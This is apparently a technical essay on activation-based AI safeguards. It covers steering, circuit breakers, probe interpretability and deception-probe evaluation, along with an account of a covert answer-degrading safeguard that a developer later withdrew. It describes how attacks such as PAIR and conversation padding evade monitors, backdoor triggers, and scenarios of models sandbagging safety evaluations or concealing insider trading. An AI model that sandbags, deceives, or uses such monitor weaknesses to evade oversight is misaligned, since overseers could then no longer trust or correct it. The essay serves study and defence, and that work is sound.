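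According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Such a mistake disrupts the user less than blocking the request would, because the user still gets an answer.

The model that takes over can also change. By the time Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the newer Opus 5. A fallback can therefore allow more harm than before even if the trigger stays the same, so testers have to assess each new fallback model. They should also test fallbacks that happen partway through a conversation, because the weaker model can build on what the stronger one has already written.

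### Adding a steering vector

Steering keeps the same model at work but changes its activations. At a chosen layer, the program adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations of each token:

$$h'_t = h_t + g_t\,\alpha\,v$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The gate $g_t$ is 1 if the trigger has fired and 0 if it hasn't. A common way to obtain $v$ is to average the activations over two sets of texts, such as refusals and compliant answers, and subtract one average from the other. The later layers process $h'_t$ as they would any other activations. The user sees an ordinary answer that differs a little or a lot from the one the model would have given without steering.

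A given steering strength doesn't have a fixed effect. Suppose the activations have a magnitude of 100, and $v$ has a magnitude of 1 and points at right angles to them. Steering turns the activations by about 6 degrees with $\alpha = 10$ and by 45 degrees with $\alpha = 100$. Only an experiment can show how much either turn changes the text, and the answer may differ between prompts and between layers. Steering also has more settings to test. A trigger that stops generation has five settings if it is tested at five thresholds, while one that steers has 75 if each threshold is tested with five strengths and three durations.

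For each setting, testers also need to measure more than whether the text ended. A steered answer might leave out the dangerous step, include it with an error, or apologise and then give it in full. Testers have to grade how much usable help remains, which can be difficult. For example, the human red-teaming in *Constitutional Classifiers++* treated an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. With that cut-off, a steered answer that meets 45% as many criteria counts as a success and one that meets 55% as a failure, though they may be equally useful to an attacker.

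Responses to harmless requests need the same grading. If the trigger fires on one by mistake, an intervention that stops the model leaves the user with no answer, while one that steers the model may produce an answer with weaker reasoning or a new error. A test that counts refusals won't detect those flawed answers, so testers have to run the steered model on ordinary tasks and compare its work with the unsteered model's.

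### Representation rerouting, a defence without a trigger

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation rerouting, an influential method that changes the model's internal states in training and needs no separate trigger. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. The training data consist of a circuit breaker set of examples that produce harmful internal states and a retain set of ordinary conversations and proper refusals.

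The first loss term applies to a harmful example $x_s$:

$$L_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos\big(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, r_{\text{cb}}(x_s)\big)\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{orig}}$ and $r_{\text{cb}}$ are the internal representations in the original and the modified model. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so training stops pushing once the harmful state is at right angles to the original one. The second term applies to a retain example $x_r$ and penalizes any movement away from the original model:

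$$L_r = \big\lVert r_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - r_{\text{cb}}(x_r) \big\rVert_2$$

The training program minimizes a weighted sum of the two, and the weights shift over $T$ steps:

$$L = \beta\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big) L_s + \beta\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_r$$

At the start, only the rerouting term counts. By the end, the two count equally.

Llama-3-8B already refused most harmful requests, so those requests rarely produced the internal states that the researchers wanted to divert. They therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. The resulting intervention acts when an attack has got past the refusal. In the paper's illustration, the model begins to comply with a request for bomb-making instructions and then produces only end-of-text markers.

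Zou and colleagues tested the model with direct requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate of these attempts fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, went from 8.05 to 8.00. Later tests showed that these first figures overstated robustness.

Because the method has no trigger, it takes little compute to run, but testers have no threshold to adjust and no score to log. They cannot look up whether the defence acted on a particular answer, so they have to compare the modified model with the original on the same prompts and infer the defence's effect from the differences.

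### SafeRI, an adapter that switches on and off

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, combine a trained change like this with a trigger. Their system, published in September 2026, works on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A linear probe on the final layer estimates whether the answer is about to become unsafe. When its score exceeds 0.8, the program switches on a LoRA adapter in the middle five layers:

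$$W' = W + g_t\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$W$ is one of the model's existing weight matrices, $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's small matrices, $r$ is their rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. When the gate $g_t$ is 0, the model computes exactly as it would without the adapter. Each time the probe's score exceeds the threshold, the adapter stays on for the next eight tokens. It always starts one token late, because the pass through the model that produces the score has already set the next token's probabilities by the time the score is available.

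To train the adapter, the researchers took unsafe answers from an existing dataset and cut each one just before its first clearly risky token. They then added a short transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The adapter learned to write the new ending, and the probe learned to recognise where the cut was made. The researchers acknowledge that where to cut is partly a matter of judgement, because an answer may become unsafe gradually.

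The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study. Safety is the average score on five benchmarks, and general ability is the average score on three. Higher is better for both.

| Setting | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI, 4-token window | 88.84 | 65.00 |
| SafeRI, 8-token window | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| SafeRI, 12-token window | 86.54 | 67.07 |
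| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |

Leaving the adapter on all the time lowers general ability by more than seven points, and using the trigger avoids nearly all of that loss. In the table, the 12-token window had no safety benefit, and the shortest window reduced general ability the most. A graded intervention needs so many tests because a longer window doesn't reliably bring more safety and less general ability.

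The effect of the threshold was just as hard to predict. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 0.45 points below the original's at a threshold of 0.7, 1.46 points above it at 0.8, and 0.89 points above it at 0.9. All five benchmarks also appear in the main results, so the researchers chose the threshold partly on the same data they used to report success. The gain might be smaller on new data.

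Ma and colleagues also examined what set off the adapter on two of the safety benchmarks. Between 3.87% and 7.95% of first activations, depending on the model and benchmark, came when the text was harmless. These figures are shares of the activations, not false alarm rates. The benchmarks consist largely of risky requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic, so harmless text would probably account for a much larger share of activations there.

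Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring a false alarm rate. For each of a set of prompts, they wrote the beginning of a safe answer and the beginning of an unsafe one. The probe flagged 92% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings it flagged were unsafe. Since there were equal numbers of safe and unsafe openings, it also flagged about 12% of the safe ones. These cases are difficult because the safe and unsafe answers respond to the same prompt.

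The safety gain mostly disappeared under attack. PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, had a success rate after ten attempts of 25.31% against the original model and 24.06% against the model with SafeRI.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A steered model still produces a normal-looking answer, so an operator can intervene without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this in Fable 5. The system card published on June 9, 2026 described an additional safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains them or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard would make Fable 5's help less effective by changing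 the prompt, applying steering vectors or using small trained LoRA-type add-ons, without switching to another model or notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic imposed the restriction because it was worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban does little to stop developers who are willing to break it. Anthropic explained why it had kept the restriction secret two days later, in a statement that *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower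 target, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with very few false positives.

This argument has some merit. Someone who learns of every block can reword a request until it is no longer blocked, but a slightly worse answer gives them much less information to work with.

The reaction was nevertheless hostile, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier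 research while hampering everyone else. Researchers also worried that they had paid for answers the company had deliberately weakened, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

Anthropic announced the change on June 10, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card the next day. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for cybersecurity and biology, and developers would receive a reason for the refusal. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint, because the restriction remained. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

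An increase in reported false positives would be hard to interpret, because users couldn't report any under the hidden version. A researcher whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would have received a poorer answer and blamed the model, the prompt or bad luck. Anthropic could still review flagged requests, but it would have lost the complaints that normally reveal what a test set left out. Its 0.03% figure estimates how much traffic the safeguard would affect, not how much of that traffic was harmless.

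The side effects were also hard to see from outside. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what looked like distress. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard. That is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't show how much worse the answers became, or whether the safeguard also affected harmless tasks.

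An outside evaluator would have had trouble detecting the safeguard. It affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three affected ones. Even if the evaluator knew which topics to test and the safeguard cut the success rate on some task from 80% to 70%, a standard statistical test would need about 290 attempts with the safeguard and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Attempts without it would have required Mythos 5 or Anthropic's cooperation. An evaluator with neither might have published a score lowered by the safeguard as the limit of Fable 5's ability at AI research. With the visible fallback, an evaluator can count the answers that carry a notice and report them separately.

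## Why the trigger is hard to explain in human terms

An evaluator who sees a notice that a fallback model wrote the answer knows that the trigger fired, but not why. The probe produces only a number. An engineer can look at the probe's weights for the reason the number was high, but a probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, and none is labeled with a concept it represents.

### Many weightings fit the same labels

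A probe's weights are one way of fitting the labels, and usually a great many others would do just as well. Suppose an engineer trains a linear probe on that layer with 3,000 labelled conversations, using one averaged list of activations $x_i$ for each. Now look for lists of numbers $u$ that satisfy

$$u \cdot x_i = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 3000$$

That is 3,000 equations in 8,192 unknowns, so at least 5,192 independent lists satisfy them all. Adding any of these to the weights leaves every training score unchanged:

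$$(w + u) \cdot x_i = w \cdot x_i$$

The original probe and the altered one have the same loss and accuracy on the training data, but they can give different results on a new conversation. If one gives the 4,017th activation a large weight and the other gives it none, we can't tell from the labels which is right.

The usual training methods favour small weights, so a linear probe comes out much the same each time it is trained, but that preference has nothing to do with harm. More data narrows the choice of weights but doesn't settle it. The 70,000 prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used give more equations than unknown weights, but many activations rise and fall together, so weight can shift from one to another with hardly any change in the probe's scores.

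Interpreting a probe's weights one at a time can also mislead. Suppose one activation equals harm plus topic and another equals topic alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only harm, so a good probe gives the second a weight of −1, even though that activation carries no information about harm.

### A probe that learns the topic

Harmful training examples usually have something else in common, such as a subject, a tone or an author, and a probe can learn to detect that instead of harm. Suppose a model has two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first is 1 if the user intends harm and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 if the text is about chemistry and 0 otherwise. The training set contains requests for help with chemical weapons, labelled harmful, and ordinary questions about cooking and travel, labelled harmless. The test set contains new examples of the same two kinds.

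If the weights start at zero, every training step moves them in proportion to the harmful activations, which are 1 for intent and 3 for chemistry. Chemistry therefore ends up with three times the weight of intent, only because the model represents it with a larger number. The table compares this probe with one that uses intent alone.

| Prompt | In the data? | $x_1 + 3x_2 - 5$ | $10x_1 - 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
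| Harmful, chemistry | Yes | +5 | +5 |
| Harmless, other subject | Yes | −5 | −5 |
| Harmless, chemistry | No | +4 | −5 |
| Harmful, other subject | No | −4 | +5 |

With a threshold at a raw score of 0, the first probe has an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1 on its own test set. But it also fires on every harmless chemistry question and misses every harmful request about anything else. The second probe classifies all four kinds of request correctly. A larger test set of the same two kinds could not distinguish the probes, because both give identical scores on those requests. Any probe with a constant of −5 and weights that satisfy $w_1 + 3w_2 = 10$ also gives those scores, including one that gives intent zero weight.

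Adding harmless chemistry questions would expose the flaw immediately, but someone has to think of chemistry first, and real activations can track thousands of things. He et al. attributed a weapons probe's false alarms to a biologist's vocabulary, but only after the false alarms had occurred.

A direction that detects something may also have little influence on what the model does. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret phrase sets off) in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a probe direction built from the questions in Anthropic's early sleeper-agent experiment worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the secret phrase itself worked better. This is weak evidence, since steering at another layer or strength might have worked, but it suggests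 that testers shouldn't assume a direction that is good for detection will also make a good steering vector.

### Breaking the score into sparse autoencoder features

If the raw activations have no names, one option is to translate them into units that do. A sparse autoencoder learns from unlabelled text to rebuild a list of activations $h$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

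$$h = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features, $c$ is a constant list, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. Multiplying by the probe's weights splits its score in the same way:

$$w \cdot h + b = (w \cdot c + b) + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. For the chemical-weapons request in the table, an engineer would hope to find a chemistry feature contributing +9 and an intent feature contributing +1, which would show that the sum comes mostly from the request's chemistry content rather than its intent.

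Engineers can also train the probe on the features directly. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a 2025 system built this way to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, engineers couldn't train the probes on real customers' details, so they used synthetic messages, but the probes had to work on real ones. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and an autoencoder splits the model's activations at layer 12 into 32,768 features. Between synthetic and real messages, the feature probe lost much less recall (the share of personal details found) than a probe on raw activations. It matched a fine-tuned text classifier at finding the exact boundaries of each item but did worse under a looser standard.

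The result surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had mostly found that features didn't help and sometimes transferred worse. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including the amount of Japanese text. On English text alone, the feature probe lost its advantage.

All of this evidence is about performance. Goodfire also argues that features can help confirm that a probe relies on meaningful signals instead of spurious correlations, and describes the features its probe used as very interpretable, but it didn't publish that analysis. The final classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Even if every feature has a clear name, combining hundreds of branching rules about them doesn't produce a reason that a person could check.

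The features' names are also uncertain. They usually come from a language model that reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a description. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested such descriptions on 512 features. A judge model was given only the description and asked to pick out new passages that activate the feature, and it recognised 71% of them. The other 29% activated the feature for reasons the description didn't cover, and a safety probe that relies on the feature will respond to such passages too.

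### Reading single neurons

An autoencoder is a second network that introduces its own errors, which is one reason some researchers have returned to studying the model's neurons directly. Each neuron computes one number from the activations it receives, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Explaining a neuron therefore requires explaining both what makes it fire and what the vector it adds does.

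*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) had already used the activations of "safety neurons" to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be harmful. Many of these neurons were also important for helpfulness. They are called safety neurons because of how the researchers found them, and they may have other functions too.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a way to find harmful text without training a detector. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picks neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and readouts from the J-lens, a method that turns an internal direction into a list of related tokens. The chosen neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers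 trained on labelled examples.

These detectors aren't trained on labels, so they can't learn a cue that happens to correlate with the labels, as the chemistry probe did. But a neuron chosen because it fires on weapons text may still respond to chemistry in general. The detectors' lower accuracy also suggests that labelled classifiers use information that the chosen neurons lack. The accuracy figures don't show whether that information is evidence of harm, correlates of it, or both.

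Researchers disagree about how far a neuron has a single meaning. The usual view has been that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have more concepts than neurons, an idea called superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known examples. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

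*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper by Anthropic fellows, reports a compatible result from examining neurons' outputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when one is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like a confused mixture of hacking and scripture, but its output is simply "John" in both cases. The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so a tester relying on it would have trouble predicting that a Bible question could set off a hacking detector built on this neuron.

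### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences, without a dictionary. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents them as addressing a weakness of earlier tools, which "don't speak for themselves". The method, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, uses two copies of the monitored model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for more accurate reconstructions.

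Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two copies first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings their score to 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

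This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even to mean what it appears to mean, since the two copies could develop a private code. The team looked for one by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered text, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. The researchers could also sometimes change the model's output by editing an explanation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to be about a mouse, turned the difference into a steering vector and applied it. The rhyme changed about half the time.

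A bigger problem is that the explanations often make false claims about the text, and more training doesn't make these less frequent. For example, the verbalizer's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that doesn't appear in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The team also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim made it worse than deleting a false one did, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

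A safety trigger is also hard to explain because the verbalizer describes the activations, not how the probe uses them. For the chemical-weapons request in the table, an accurate explanation would mention both harm and chemistry, but it wouldn't show which one raised the probe's score. The missing 20% to 40% of the variance may also include the single direction that a linear probe reads. That direction may account for so little of the total variance that an explanation can omit it and still score well.

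Claims about what the model believes are even harder to check, because there is no record of what it actually believes. To test whether explanations could reveal that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the inputs in ways that should raise or lower that suspicion. The explanations changed as predicted, which supports the method in general but can't confirm that any individual explanation is correct.

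The team had more success using explanations to decide what to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they confirmed the cause when they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with answers in the original language.

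### Writing text that excites the probe

De Schamphelaere and colleagues replace the description with an example. They fine-tune a copy of the monitored model to take any direction $v$ and write text $x$ that pushes the activations that way. The reward is

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the list of activations at token $t$ when the unmodified model reads the text. Anyone can check the result by running that model on the text and measuring. A false description is hard to catch, but an example either excites the direction or doesn't.

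The main test used steering vectors for 334 known concepts in Qwen3.6-27B. A judge model read eight texts generated by the text-writing model and chose the concept from ten candidates. The judge was right 95.8% of the time with these texts, 92.8% with a natural language autoencoder, and 61.4% with the best-matching passages from a collection of 10 million tokens. On 119 vectors for personality traits and opinions, the text-writing model scored 83.7% and the autoencoder 85.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

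The method accepts any direction, so an engineer could give it a probe's weights. The published tests cover other kinds of direction. The probe in the table, with weights (1, 3), shows what could go wrong. A harmful chemistry request has a cosine of 1.00 with that direction, a harmless chemistry question 0.95, and a harmful request on another subject 0.32. The reward therefore favours a request for chemical weapons, and an engineer who read that request would wrongly conclude that the probe detects what it should.

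The engineer can also edit the text and rerun the model. Removing the harmful intent and keeping the chemistry lowers the score only from +5 to +4, while removing the chemistry and keeping the intent lowers it to −4. These edits show that the score depends mostly on the chemistry, which the engineer couldn't tell from the most strongly activating text alone. An engineer who didn't try the right edits could still miss this.

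The method's main weakness is coverage. The reward goes to the single best match, so the texts for a given direction are similar to one another. Descriptions written from these texts identified only 38% of the passages that activate a feature, about half the share for descriptions written from real passages. For 6.5% of features, none of 64 attempts produced activation. Such failures were most common for rare features and those tied to position. Every attempt failed for 29% of features relating to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of topic features.

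The researchers also planted backdoors and gave the model the direction that each one responded to. 69% of the generated texts named the trigger when it was a theme such as Norway or violins, but none did when it was a three-digit code. If a safety probe had learned to respond to some exact string that recurred in its training data, this method might well miss it.

### Building the trigger from named elements

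All the methods so far try to explain a direction after the fact. In Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, published in January, the explanation comes first. The system defines 23 elements, such as "threaten", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools", and a separate rule combines them for each kind of misuse. The rule for phishing is

$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click or enter} \vee \text{provide or give} \vee \text{personal information})$$

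where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The trigger fires if the model is writing content and either directs someone to click a link or provide something, or deals with personal information.

GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short samples for each element. The monitored model then revised each sample while instructed to think about the element, and the researchers recorded the outputs of its attention layers, the parts that draw on earlier tokens. A small recurrent network learned to recognise all 23 elements from these recordings. In use, an element counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation. When a rule fires, the operator can see which elements and tokens triggered it.

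The main test used Mistral-7B and covered nine kinds of misuse, with 500 closely related harmless conversations for each. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with a conventional activation classifier that they trained on whole misuse conversations.

| | GAVEL | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| False alarms, harmless phishing-related conversations | 0% | 35% |
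| False alarms, UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |
| False alarms, DialogSum | 0.8% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. UltraChat and DialogSum are public collections of ordinary conversations. GAVEL did much better on the lookalikes its rules were designed to handle than on ordinary chat, which they weren't designed for.

The false alarm rates also vary within the paper. For harmless e-commerce conversations, the rate is 0% in the main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in an experiment testing which activations to read, though the detector appears to be the same in all three. When the team's automated tool wrote the elements and rules for phishing prompts from an outside dataset, the resulting system caught 76% of them. It caught between 91% and 98% of the prompts in outside sets of political and hateful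 content. The paper reports no false alarm rates for that experiment.

A readable rule can reveal some flaws without an experiment. The rule for election propaganda fires on "create content" together with "electoral politics", so it could block a student who wants an essay about the electoral college. Finding the same flaw in an ordinary probe would take a lucky test case. Rozenfeld and colleagues also show a harmless lesson on database queries that all the other systems flagged. They could only guess at the reason, which may have been a remark that some queries return arbitrary results.

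But much of the difficulty now lies in explaining the element detectors. "Build trust" is a readable name for the output of a neural network trained on a few hundred sentences, and that network may have learned to detect politeness instead. GPT-4.1 wrote both the sentences that trained the detectors and the conversations that tested the rules, so the detectors could have learned a quirk of its style and still done well in testing. An auditor can see from the names what the designers meant the detectors to find, but still has to work out what each of the 23 actually finds.

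The smaller questions are easier to test. An auditor can write polite sentences that build no trust and see whether the detector fires, without knowing anything about scams. In one such test, a system trained only on English samples caught between 86% and 98% of harmful conversations across four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin, with at most 2% false alarms. The detectors evidently don't depend on particular English words.

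But combining elements also introduces errors. If a rule needs two elements and the system catches each 95% of the time, independently, the rule catches only about 90% of cases. "Create content" appears in four of the nine rules, so a fault in that one detector affects all four. And because an element counts from its first appearance onwards, two harmless passages many turns apart can together satisfy a rule. The same design probably accounts for some of GAVEL's resistance to attackers who pad a conversation with innocent text, since padding can add elements but can't erase those that have already appeared. Under that attack, GAVEL still caught at least 86% of each kind of misuse, while GPT-4 reading the text caught between 0% and 55%.

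### Whether performance is enough

Google and Anthropic chose among probe designs by error rate, without knowing what the weights meant. There are good reasons to do this. An operator wants few false alarms and few misses, and a random sample of real traffic gives a fair estimate of the false alarm rate on that traffic, whatever the probe has learned. Relying on a correlate does no harm if it holds as well in use as it did in the test. A fluent but false explanation may also persuade a reviewer to approve a bad probe. Requiring explanations can reduce accuracy too, as the results for single neurons and GAVEL's results on ordinary chat suggest.

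The opposing argument starts from the table of two probes, which had identical test results even though one of them fails on every case outside the test. Sampling real traffic would catch the false alarms on chemistry students, but it would be much less effective at finding the misses, because harmful requests are rare and attackers look for the kinds that a probe doesn't cover. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that safety-critical settings need exact definitions of a violation that an auditor can inspect. People whose requests a system has blocked also have an interest in such definitions.

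Anthropic's interpretability team has moved part of the way towards the first view. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now gives priority to work that could affect safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. But Lindsey also cites the need to investigate incidents and explain them publicly, which often requires knowing what a model was thinking when it acted, and an error rate doesn't provide that information.

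Both sides could agree to judge explanations by whether they help people find failures that the test set missed. To test this, researchers could give two groups of testers the same probe and the same amount of time, give only one group the explanations, and count the new errors each group finds. If the explanations don't help, the case for relying on performance gets stronger.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a whole model. They asked AI agents to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to natural language explanations found the root cause more often than those without, and they could find it even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. This kind of experiment would be easier to score on a safety probe, because testers can run every case they think of through the probe and see whether it fires.

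## Finding test cases with labels that can be trusted

A tester can see whether a probe fires on a new case. To score the result as a catch, a miss or a false alarm, the tester also has to know whether the probe should have fired, and for that relies on the label someone gave the case.

Experts can usually label misuse by reading the text. A chemist can judge whether a set of instructions would help someone make a nerve agent, and two chemists who disagree can point to the sentence they disagree about. But a label for deception depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and nobody can observe either directly. For example, "I don't know" is a lie only if the model knows the answer.

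### What AUROC measures and how wrong labels distort it

Most studies of deception probes report AUROC, which here is the probability that a random deceptive answer scores above a random honest one. If three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the deceptive answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A value below 0.5 means honest answers tend to score higher, so the probe is inverted on that data.

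AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be very high for a probe that is useless at any practical threshold. Suppose 2% of honest answers score above every deceptive answer and the other 98% score below all of the deceptive answers. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, the probe detects none of the deceptive ones.

Random labelling errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If a share $e$ of the labels in each class is wrong and the detector's true AUROC is $A$, the measured value is

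$$A' = e + (1 - 2e)\,A$$

A perfect detector scores 0.90 on data with 10% wrong labels. Systematic labelling errors can instead raise a detector's score. If testers label every answer given after an instruction to lie as a lie, a probe that detects the instruction gets a perfect score, whether or not it can detect lying.

### A deception probe and the labels behind it

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate on unrelated chat, their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers. The team still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

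The catch rate now looks too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and reported in *Did you lie?* that they had found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the catch rate at 1% false alarms to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't involve a threshold.

The training labels are also open to doubt. In one of the two training sets, the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement follows either instruction. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Training leaves out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't simply judge whether the statement is true. The probe is meant to learn the intention to deceive, but the label records only the instruction. *The Truth Was Never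 Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained this way could still tell the instructions apart when the inserted answer left out the fact the model might have lied about, but that they didn't rank actual lies consistently on the model's own answers.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried the same pair of instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The mean AUROC was 0.689 over ten test sets, and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. Picking the best wording for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but that requires seeing the results first.

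Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a developer should decide which kind of deception it fears and build a probe for that kind. This is sensible, but the developer would need labelled examples of the kind it fears most.

### Why examples of strategic deception are scarce

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have the examples they need to show that a deception detector works. They need cases they can confidently label as strategic deception, and honest cases to compare them with. Strategic deception, the main reason to want a detector, is when a system tries to give people a false belief to get something it wants. For instance, a model might do badly on a test so that its developers release it.

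Much deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex than to a strategy. A stick insect misleads birds without planning anything, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is thinking about what the opponent believes. An experimenter can tell habit from strategy by changing the other party's beliefs. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who has clearly stopped believing it, the dog is probably acting from habit.

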